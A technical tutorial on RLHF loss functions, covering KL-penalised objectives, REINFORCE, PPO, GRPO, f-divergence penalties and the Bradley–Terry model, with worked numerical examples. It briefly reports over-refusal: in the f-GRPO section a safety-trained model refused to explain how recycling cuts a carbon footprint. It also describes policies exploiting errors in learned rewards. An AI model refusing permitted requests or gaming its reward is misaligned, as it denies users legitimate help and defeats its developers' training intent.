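# Loss functions in RLHF: learning from preferences compared with maximising an explicit reward

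## Policies, rewards and human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its responses. It suits tasks that are hard to specify but easy to judge. For example, nobody can write a program that measures how good a summary is, but most readers can say which of two summaries they prefer. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits the method with ChatGPT's success and lists Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 among the models that have relied on it since.

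To train a model on human judgements, developers must first turn the judgements into a loss, a formula that measures how badly the model is doing and that training tries to reduce. There are two main ways to do this. Developers can convert the judgements into a reward, a number for each response, and train the model to produce responses with high rewards. Or they can use the judgements directly in the model's loss, without fitting a separate reward. In theory the two methods sometimes produce exactly the same model, but in practice they often do not, and the result depends a good deal on what the developers assumed about the reward.

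### Policy and reward

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text so far, it gives a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response y gives the probability of the whole response to a prompt x:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards for them. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to those actions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treats a language model as a policy. The prompt x might be an article of up to 1,000 words, and the response y a 100-word summary. The entire response is a single action, and a complete episode consists of one prompt, one response and one reward. Lambert points out that this is simpler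 than the usual problems of steering a robot or playing a game, because a response normally does not determine the next prompt.

The reference policy, π_ref, is the model that training starts from. Developers keep a frozen copy of it to measure how much π has changed during training.

The reward r(x, y) is a number that measures how good y is as a response to prompt x. Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and, to keep the arithmetic short, only three responses are possible. A is wrong, B is right but vague, and C is right and clear.

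| Response | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 |

The reference policy produces the worst response most often. Its expected reward, the average over many draws, weights each reward by the probability of the response:

E[r] = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7

The maximum is 2, which a policy reaches only by always answering C. A real model has too many possible responses to write out this sum, so training programs estimate it from a sample of responses and also average over many prompts. The three-response case can be solved by hand, and later calculations start from this table.

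### Losses, gradient steps and three formulas

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers written θ. Ziegler and colleagues worked with a model of 774 million parameters, and the largest version of GPT-3 has 175 billion. A training loss L(θ) assigns a number to each setting of the parameters. The gradient ∇L(θ) says, for every parameter, how quickly the loss rises when that parameter rises a little. A gradient step moves all of them a short way in the opposite direction:

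θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Training repeats this step many times, each time on a small batch of data. When the goal is to maximise a quantity such as expected reward, the loss is its negative. Expected reward is an average over responses that the policy itself generates, so changing θ also changes which responses it generates. Policy-gradient methods are designed to handle this complication.

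Most of the losses in this field come from three formulas. All logarithms are natural ones.

Cross-entropy measures how badly predicted probabilities p fit observed outcomes μ:

H(μ, p) = −Σ_i μ(i) log p(i)

When the outcome is certain, this reduces to −log p, where p is the probability assigned to what happened. A prediction of 0.9 for the actual outcome gives a loss of 0.11, a prediction of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a prediction of 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates responses that people have written, uses this loss with −log π(y|x) for each human response y. The loss measures only departure from the human text, so, as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observe in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, it does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice among synonyms.

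The logistic function turns any number z into a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ(z) gives 0.5 at z = 0, about 0.73 at z = 1 and about 0.88 at z = 2. It also satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Here it mainly converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

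KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The KL divergence of π from π_ref is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Its value depends on their order. If π_ref is a fair coin and π is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.37, but swapping them gives 0.51. The divergence is infinite if π gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under π_ref.

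With these in hand one can write down the objective that most of the subject revolves around:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference policy. A large β holds the policy near its starting point, and a small one lets it move further to increase reward; in the sky example β is 1. The KL penalty is there mainly because the reward is usually an estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that a policy trained on a learned reward alone may exploit the errors in it. Stiennon and colleagues similarly say that the policy should not drift towards responses unlike any that the reward model saw in training, and they add that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a text and relied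 on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so in that case the penalty also helped define the task.

Implementations usually give the reward once, at the end of the response. They apply the KL penalty at each token, subtracting roughly β(log π − log π_ref).

### Why people compare instead of scoring

Although the objective needs a number for each response, researchers have mostly asked people to compare responses rather than score them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare short video clips because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In early experiments with text, Ziegler and colleagues also found that raters struggled to make fine distinctions when giving absolute scores.

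*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) provides better evidence. It reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people in each. Some participants gave numerical answers, and others saw the same items in pairs and picked the larger. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets. For two tasks without a right answer, they counted disagreements between participants instead. Direct comparison had the lower error rate in all seven experiments. The rate was 6% for comparisons and 18% for converted numbers when people judged the areas of circles, and 17% and 46% for distances between cities, but the gap was much smaller for advertising taglines, at 29% and 31%. Comparing was also quicker in every experiment.

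Comparisons can give better estimates than scores, even though sorting scores also produces comparisons, because people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. But a single comparison yields only one bit of information, and a score can yield more. Shah and colleagues therefore conclude that comparisons give the better final estimate only when their noise is low enough, and they recommend a small trial on items with known answers before choosing between the two.

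Raters also use scales differently. In a study of aesthetic judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and that the share of scores at the extremes of 1 or 5 ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another. A 4 therefore does not mean the same thing from both of these annotators. Annotators agreed somewhat more on the order of the items when they made pairwise judgements, with a rank correlation between an annotator and the group consensus of 0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 with scores. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) likewise reports that its eight participants were more consistent, and also faster, when comparing captions than when rating them.

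Another argument for comparisons is that they can work better than exact scores even when the labeller makes no mistakes. Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward, then fitted one reward model to its comparisons and another to its exact scores. On simulated robotics tasks the comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in scale that predicting them was a hard regression problem. On Atari games, where the researchers had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

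Comparisons are still noisy data. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) screened and trained their labellers for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, but the labellers still agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A comparison also doesn't show whether either response is good, only which is better.

### How the three-stage sequence arose

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on simulated robotics tasks and Atari games. A person watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose the better one. One neural network learned a reward that predicted these choices, and a second network, the policy, trained on that predicted reward while new comparisons kept arriving. With about 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight robotics tasks. The researchers also taught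 a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without a hand-written reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models two years later and added a KL penalty, which they took from earlier work on dialogue and music. Their labellers picked the best of four texts. With 5,000 such choices, they trained a model to continue stories in a given style, and people preferred its output to the original model's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summarisation, where after 60,000 choices the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying.

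Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation with larger models, a policy first trained by supervised fine-tuning on human summaries, and much closer contact with the labellers. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size with supervised training alone.

The version that became standard is that of Ouyang and colleagues, who built InstructGPT at OpenAI with the help of about 40 contractors. It has three stages:

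1. Supervised fine-tuning of GPT-3 on demonstrations of good responses, for about 13,000 prompts.
2. Training of a reward model on human rankings of between four and nine responses each, for about 33,000 prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning against that reward model, with a KL penalty, on about 31,000 further prompts that needed no human labels.

Labellers preferred the output of the smallest InstructGPT model, at 1.3 billion parameters, to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

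Developers now add to these stages. Lambert describes recipes with many rounds, in which a further phase of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. This phase was central to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is an alternative to using a separate reward model, and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* presents it as a solution to the same penalised objective.

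### Four assumptions about the reward

The simplest assumption is that a reward function already exists. For example, a program can run code against a set of tests, or compare a final answer with the known one, and return a number for any response. The remaining problem is to maximise that number.

More often, developers assume that a reward underlies people's choices between pairs of outputs. Christiano and colleagues say that, in the ideal case, a reward function generates a person's preferences if the person always prefers the clip with the higher total reward. Real raters are inconsistent, so in practice the reward determines only the probability of each choice. The fitted reward model is then a proxy for a true reward that nobody can observe directly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes it as a hope rather than a guarantee that raising the proxy reward will also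 raise the true reward.

People can also give scores, approvals (a thumbs up or down on a single response) or rankings of several responses. These carry different information from a pairwise comparison and need different losses, unless one converts them into pairs. Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four responses gave six pairs and one of nine gave 36.

The last possibility is that no single reward exists. Suppose that a majority of raters prefer A to B, a majority prefer B to C, and a majority prefer C to A. No reward function can reproduce that pattern, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Individual raters may also have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies three assumptions in the standard pipeline: that each person holds a preference about the response, that the labelling task captures it,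 and that pooling the labels recovers the true signal when people disagree. The paper argues that these assumptions hold well for some tasks and annotators but hardly at all for others, where people produce labels without having a preference, and that the field still lacks the tools to tell which labels reflect real preferences.

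## Maximising an explicit reward

Once the reward is settled, what remains is to find the policy that maximises the penalised objective:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

This problem has an exact solution, which takes a few lines of algebra to derive. Nobody can compute it for a real language model, so developers approximate it with gradient steps, usually using REINFORCE, PPO or GRPO. These algorithms do not all lead to the same policy.

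### The exact solution

Both terms of J are averages over the same responses, so they combine into one sum:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Taking −β outside the sum, and writing r/β as log exp(r/β), gives

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the expression under π does not sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum turns it into a proper distribution:

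Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Substituting Z(x) π\*(y|x) back into the sum leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*)

The policy appears only in the second term, which is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise. So π\* is the only optimal policy, and the maximum value of J is β log Z(x).

For the sky example, with β = 1, the calculation looks like this:

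| Response | Reference probability | exp(r/β) | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.529 |

The products sum to Z = 2.793. Expected reward rises from 0.7 to 1.35, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.32, so J is 1.03. A policy that always answers C would get the full reward of 2, but its KL divergence would be log 5, or 1.61, so J would be only 0.39, which is lower than the 0.7 for no training at all. The probability that the best policy gives C depends on β, and is only 0.26 at β = 5 but more than 0.9999 at β = 0.1.

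Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt does not change π\*, because the extra factor cancels in Z. Multiplying every reward by 2 has the same effect as halving β. A response with zero probability under π_ref also has zero probability under π\*, however high its reward. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, note that at the optimum r − β log(π\*/π_ref) is the same for every response to a prompt. DPO starts from this identity. In the example, the expression equals 1.03 for A, B and C.

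Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, describe π\* as a compromise between two distributions, the reference policy and one proportional to exp(r). π\* is their weighted geometric average, with weights 1 and 1/β. Statisticians call this way of combining distributions logarithmic pooling.

### Why the formula is not enough

Z(x) is difficult to compute because it is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens, and computing Z(x) would require a reward for each one.

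Generating text from π\* one token at a time is no easier. The correct probability of the first token is

π\*(y₁|x) = π_ref(y₁|x) · E_ref[exp(r/β) | y₁] / Z(x)

where E_ref averages over all the ways in which the reference policy might continue after y₁. To choose the first word properly, one would have to know how well every continuation turns out. It is possible to draw whole responses from π_ref and keep each with a probability proportional to exp(r/β), which gives exact samples from π\*. In the sky example that would keep 38% of the draws. On a hard prompt, where good responses are rare, it would throw nearly everything away. Developers therefore adjust the parameters θ until the model itself comes close to π\*.

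### The policy gradient

The gradient of expected reward is

∇E[r] = Σ_y r(x, y) ∇π(y|x)

This is again a sum over all texts. But the chain rule for logarithms says that ∇log π = ∇π/π, so ∇π = π ∇log π. With this log-derivative identity the sum becomes an average over responses from the policy:

∇E[r] = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) = E[r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x)]

A training program can estimate the gradient of the expected reward by averaging r ∇log π over sampled responses, where r is the reward for a response and π is the probability the model assigns to it. This doesn't require differentiating the reward, so the reward can come from a compiler or a person as well as from a neural network.

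The probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of ∇log π is zero:

E[∇log π(y|x)] = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

One can therefore subtract any number b from the reward r without changing the gradient, as long as b does not depend on the response. Such a number is called a baseline, and the difference r − b is called the advantage of the response. The usual baseline is an estimate of the average reward for the prompt.

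In the three-response example, let the parameters be three logits z_A, z_B and z_C, with each probability proportional to e^z. For this parametrisation the gradient works out to

∂E[r]/∂z_i = π_i (r_i − E[r])

At the start E[r] is 0.7, so the gradient is 0.5 × (0 − 0.7) = −0.35 for A, 0.3 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.09 for B and 0.2 × (2 − 0.7) = 0.26 for C. The KL penalty contributes nothing yet, since its gradient is zero where π equals π_ref. One step with a learning rate of 1 moves the probabilities to 0.375, 0.349 and 0.276 and lifts expected reward to 0.90. B gains probability at first because its reward is above average, but it loses probability later as the average rises, and ends at 0.292.

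Sampling only one response gives a noisy estimate of this gradient. Subtracting a baseline from the reward can greatly reduce the noise without changing the estimate's average. The total variance of the single-sample estimate is 0.82 without a baseline and 0.25 with a baseline of 0.7. Adding 10 to every reward would leave the average gradient unchanged but raise the variance without a baseline to about 75. With a baseline of 10.7, the variance would stay at 0.25.

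### REINFORCE and PPO

REINFORCE is the plainest algorithm built on this estimate. It samples N responses from the current policy and takes a gradient step on

L = −(1/N) Σ_i (r_i − b) log π(y_i|x)

treating each advantage as a fixed number. The formula is supervised fine-tuning with weights, except that the model supplies its own examples and the weight is negative for responses that are worse than the baseline. The samples are good for one step only, because the derivation assumed that they came from the current policy.

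The KL penalty can be treated as part of the reward. Differentiating J by the same steps gives a policy gradient in which the reward is r − β log(π/π_ref), so a program can simply subtract the penalty from the reward. According to Yao and colleagues, each token's penalty should include its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens, because it affects which tokens come later. It should not include the log-ratios of earlier tokens, which it could not have influenced.

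REINFORCE does not normalise the scale of the reward, and its baseline removes only a constant offset. Doubling every reward therefore doubles the reward part of the gradient and shifts the optimum exactly as halving β would.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, lets developers take several gradient steps on each batch of samples. After one of these steps the policy π is no longer quite the policy π_old that generated the batch. PPO corrects for the difference with the ratio of their probabilities for each token,

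ρ_t = π(y_t | x, y₁…y_{t−1}) / π_old(y_t | x, y₁…y_{t−1})

and maximises the average of

min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t)

where A_t is the advantage of the token and the clip function cuts ρ_t off at the two limits. Take ε = 0.2 and treat response C as a single token with an advantage of 1.3. Its probability starts at 0.2, and once it passes 0.24 the clipped expression is flat, so this batch cannot push it any further. Response A, with an advantage of −0.7, gets no further push downwards once its probability drops below 0.4. If a step has moved a probability the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped expression, and the gradient is still there to correct it.

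PPO also trains a value function, a second network that takes the prompt and the response so far and predicts the reward still to come. The advantage compares the actual outcome with this prediction, so tokens in the same response can receive different credit. Implementations usually include the KL penalty in the reward. As in REINFORCE, the balance between reward and penalty depends on the size of the rewards relative to β. Clipping limits how much the policy changes per batch but doesn't affect this balance. The value function also has to predict rewards on whatever scale they have, so a poorly chosen scale can cause problems there too.

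### GRPO and the scale of the reward

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work in 2024 and then used to train its R1 models, has no value function. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Every token of response i gets the advantage A_i. The loss uses these advantages in PPO's clipped objective and adds the KL penalty as a separate term instead of including it in the reward. If a group of four draws from the sky example contains A, A, B and C, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 2, and the advantages are −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. Rewards of 0, 0, 10 and 20 would give the same advantages. If all four responses earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the clipped objective gives no gradient for that group.

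GRPO discards the scale of the reward for each prompt. Vojnovic and Yun show that with groups of two, the better response always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, so GRPO uses only their ranking.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards also changes the relative weight of the KL penalty. Vojnovic and Yun find that, in the limit of large groups, the effective penalty is β times the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. As a policy settles on one answer, its rewards vary less, so the penalty weakens when the policy is furthest from its starting point.

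For rewards of 0 and 1, there is a neat way to see what GRPO maximises instead of expected reward. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. The gradient of expected reward is ∇p, and the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1−p)), so with large groups GRPO follows

∇p / √(p(1−p)) = ∇[2 arcsin √p]

Ordinary policy gradient gives the same weight to every prompt's p, the probability that a sampled answer is correct. GRPO multiplies that weight by 2 when p is 0.5, and by about 10 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. However, few groups produce any gradient when p is that close to 0 or 1. With p = 0.01 and eight samples per group, 92% of groups contain no correct answer and so produce no gradient.

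Yao and colleagues use this result to explain why GRPO cannot treat the KL penalty as PPO does. Subtracting the penalty from the reward before normalising changes the group's mean and standard deviation. When every response in a group is right, for example, the responses differ only in their KL penalties, and normalisation enlarges these differences to the same scale as differences in correctness. When they subtracted the penalty first on three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters, training collapsed on all of them.

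The standard arrangement, with the penalty as a separate term, has its own defect. GRPO estimates the KL divergence from samples with the formula π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1. The average of this formula over the policy's responses is the correct divergence. Its gradient is another matter, because differentiating the formula at fixed samples ignores the fact that the samples themselves depend on θ. Vojnovic and Yun show that what GRPO actually follows is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), with the two policies swapped. The policy at which training comes to rest is then

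π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) / (1 − a(y)/β)

where a(y) is the normalised advantage, and the exponential has gone. Solving this for the sky example in the large-group limit, with β = 1, gives the following:

| Response | Reference policy | Exact optimum of J | GRPO's resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.179 | 0.172 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.292 | 0.186 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.529 | 0.642 |

GRPO can settle much further from the exact optimum of J. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives the right one with probability 0.01. At β = 0.5, the exact optimum of J raises that probability to 0.07, while GRPO settles at 0.80. At β = 0.04, the default in Hugging Face's TRL library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote, GRPO raises it above 0.998 from any non-zero starting probability. These results are for an idealised GRPO, with no clipping and enough samples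 to find the right answer, but they suggest that β means something quite different in GRPO than in the textbook objective.

Yao and colleagues propose a correction that computes GRPO's advantage from the rewards alone, then subtracts from each token's advantage β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token onwards. On the 30-billion-parameter model, this beat both ordinary GRPO and GRPO with no KL penalty on all six mathematics benchmarks, measured by the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, it scored 45%, against 22% with the usual penalty and 27% with none. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the usual penalty did better than the correction on four of the six benchmarks, including AIME 2025, where it scored 51% against 42%. The correction is mathematically sound, but whether it helps seems to depend on the model.

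### What the value of the loss says

In supervised learning, the training data stay the same, so a falling cross-entropy means that the model fits them better. A policy-gradient loss is designed to have the right gradient, and its value is a poor guide to whether the policy is improving.

The sky example shows this for REINFORCE. With the average reward as the baseline, the expected value of the loss is 0.28 at the reference policy, where expected reward is 0.7. At π\* the loss is −0.32 and expected reward is 1.35. For a policy that always answers C, the loss is 0 and expected reward is at its maximum of 2. Someone watching only the loss would conclude that training had improved the policy and then made it worse, although expected reward rose throughout.

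In GRPO the reward part of the loss starts from zero with every new batch. The advantages in a group sum to zero, and at the first step all the ratios are 1. In the large-group limit, Vojnovic and Yun show, the reward term is

(E_π[r] − E_{π_old}[r]) / σ_old

where σ_old is the standard deviation of the reward under π_old. It compares the policy with its own previous version, so a policy that has improved a hundred times looks no different from one that has yet to start. The KL term, meanwhile, tends to grow as the policy moves away from π_ref, and the total loss may climb slowly during a perfectly healthy run. Developers have to follow the average reward, the KL divergence and performance on held-out tasks instead.

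### Answer-checking programs and reward models

None of these formulas depends on where r comes from. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when r comes from a program that checks answers, and it is the second stage of two-stage RLHF when r comes from a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The code for the policy's loss can be identical in both cases.

In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested GRPO with both rule-based and learned rewards. For mathematics, the reward was 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. A Qwen2.5-Math model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 21% to 72% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 26% to 61% on the harder MATH500. For safety training, no program can decide whether a response is acceptable, so the rewards came from a small network trained on human preferences about helpfulness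 and harmlessness. GRPO did badly with these rewards, and one of the resulting models refused even to say how recycling could reduce a carbon footprint. This is a case of over-optimisation, the exploitation of errors in an imperfect reward, which the loss function does not prevent.

Some developers add the two kinds of reward together, which makes scale matter again. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a medical model whose reward combined yes-or-no checks, worth 0 or 1, with the unbounded scores of a reward model. If the scores range over ten points, they outweigh the checks. GRPO's normalisation does not correct this, because it rescales the total without changing the proportions within it. The developers therefore standardised each component before adding them, using a mean and standard deviation that they measured once and kept fixed. Recalculating these statistics during training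 would have made them shift quickly in the early stages, causing the updates to oscillate.

### Replacing the KL penalty

KL(π‖π_ref) is one of many ways to measure how far a policy has moved. It belongs to the family of f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the usual penalty, which the literature calls the reverse KL. Choosing f(u) = −log u gives the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). (Vojnovic and Yun use these two names the other way round.) As *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) sets out, the family also contains total variation distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL, and any of them can take the place of the KL term in the objective.

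The optimum changes shape with f. Setting the derivative of the penalised objective to zero, with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, gives r − β f′(π/π_ref) = λ wherever π is positive. For the reverse KL, f′ is a logarithm, and solving for π brings back the exponential formula. For the forward KL the solution is

π(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x, y))

which falls off much more gently as the reward drops. In the sky example:

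| Response | Reverse KL, β = 1 | Forward KL, β = 1 | Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | Forward KL, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.179 | 0.212 | 0.000000005 | 0.025 |
| B | 0.292 | 0.222 | 0.00007 | 0.029 |
| C | 0.529 | 0.566 | 0.9999 | 0.946 |

At β = 1, both policies have an expected reward of 1.35 and differ only in how they spread the rest of the probability. At β = 0.1, the reverse KL reduces the probability of A to almost zero, while the forward KL keeps it at one response in forty. Textbooks such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describe the reverse KL as mode-seeking and the forward KL as mode-covering. The reverse KL allows a policy to concentrate on a few good responses, whereas the forward KL heavily penalises dropping any response the reference policy produces.

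*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the contrast to tasks with right and wrong answers. An ideal target for these tasks would give wrong answers zero probability. The reverse KL from such a target is infinite for any policy that gives any probability to a wrong answer, so training cannot use it, whereas the forward KL stays finite. The paper attributes collapse onto a few safe answers to the standard objective, and argues that an objective based on the forward KL could in principle avoid it.

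Changing the penalty has a limited effect. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that under a fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty, the best policy puts almost all its probability on a single strategy once that strategy's lead in reward is large enough compared with β. The last column of the table already shows a shift in this direction.

The most direct test of other penalties comes from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write database queries in SQL and scored it on Bird, which resembles the training data, on Spider, a different SQL benchmark, and on mathematics, which it had not trained on at all. Each figure is a percentage of problems solved:

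| Penalty | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Training made every model better on its first attempt but worse over 16 attempts, so each has lost some variety in its answers. The forward and reverse KL penalties perform equally well on Bird, but they differ in how well the model retains its abilities outside the training data. On mathematics, the reverse KL penalty did even worse than no penalty.

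Li and colleagues changed more than the penalty. They applied the new penalties only to prompts that the starting model already solved in at least six of eight attempts, and left the harder ones unpenalised. When they used all the prompts both to maximise the reward and to apply the Jensen–Shannon penalty, performance over 16 attempts rose to 76.6%, above the starting model, but first-attempt accuracy fell to 57.4%, below plain GRPO. Apart from a constant, the forward KL is the average of −log π(y|x) over responses from the reference policy, which is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the model's own earlier answers. Li and colleagues compare it to rehearsal. One can generate these answers once, before training, and then do without the reference model.

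Yao and colleagues got the opposite result. With their correction, reverse KL worked better than forward KL on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They suspect that forward KL kept the model's answers more random than is useful in mathematics. The experiments differ in model, task and choice of prompts, so they do not show which divergence is better in general.

f-GRPO, the method that gives Haldar and colleagues their title, also uses f-divergences, though not as a replacement for the penalty. It divides each group of responses into those with above-average and below-average rewards. The loss then raises the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) of the better responses and lowers that of the worse ones, by way of functions derived from f. At its minimum, the loss gives an estimate of the f-divergence between the two sets. With unlimited samples and suitable functions, each round of training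 would leave probability only on the responses that were above average in the round before. In the sky example that would eliminate A in the first round and B in the second, at any value of β, so the method heads for the maximum reward and not for π\*.

The mathematics experiments covered six divergences, two model sizes and three training sets. By average rank over five benchmarks, f-GRPO did better than GRPO in 30 of these 36 cases, tied in one and did worse in five. The Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger divergences did better than GRPO in every case. The margins were small, though. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on LIMR, one of the harder sets, GRPO scored 60.6% on MATH500 and the six variants scored between 61.2% and 61.9%. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, three of the six variants did worse than GRPO.

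The choice of divergence mattered much more with the learned reward model. On a combined score for safety and general ability, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 38 with GRPO and from 37 to 55 with f-GRPO, depending on the divergence. Adding a loss computed directly on human preference pairs raised the range to 53–66.

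## Learning a reward from pairwise comparisons

To turn raters' choices between pairs of responses into a reward, developers need a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater picks one response over the other depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards.

### From noisy judgements to choice probabilities

Suppose that each response has a fixed utility u(x, y), a number for how much the rater likes it. On any one occasion the rater perceives this utility with a random error, as u + ε, and picks whichever response seems better at that moment. Louis Thurstone proposed this account in 1927 and assumed that the errors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. If each error has standard deviation s, the difference between two of them has standard deviation s√2, and the rater prefers y to y′ with probability

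P(y ≻ y′) = Φ((u − u′) / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Statisticians call this the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

The Bradley–Terry model follows from a different error, the Gumbel distribution, which falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)). Write a = e^u and b = e^(u′). The perceived utility of y is then below t with probability exp(−a e^(−t)), and that of y′ with probability exp(−b e^(−t)). To get the probability that y wins, multiply the density of y's perceived utility at t by the probability that y′ is lower, and integrate over t:

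P(y ≻ y′) = ∫ a e^(−t) exp(−a e^(−t)) · exp(−b e^(−t)) dt = a / (a + b)

The integral is easy because the integrand is a/(a + b) times another Gumbel density, which integrates to 1. Dividing top and bottom by a gives

P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − u′))) = σ(u − u′)

If the rewards in the sky example are the rater's utilities, the rater prefers C to B with probability σ(1) = 0.731, B to A with the same probability, and C to A with probability σ(2) = 0.881.

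Each error distribution has a psychological justification, which Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace to work from 1967. The argument is that an impression arises from many small stimuli. The impression is approximately normal if it is the average of these stimuli, and usually follows a Gumbel distribution if it is the strongest of them. The two fitted models are usually very similar. With normal errors of the same variance as the Gumbel ones, the probabilities in the sky example would be 0.709 and 0.865. The models differ more when the utilities are far apart. At a gap of 6, the worse response wins about once in 400 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and once in 2,100 under Thurstone–Mosteller.

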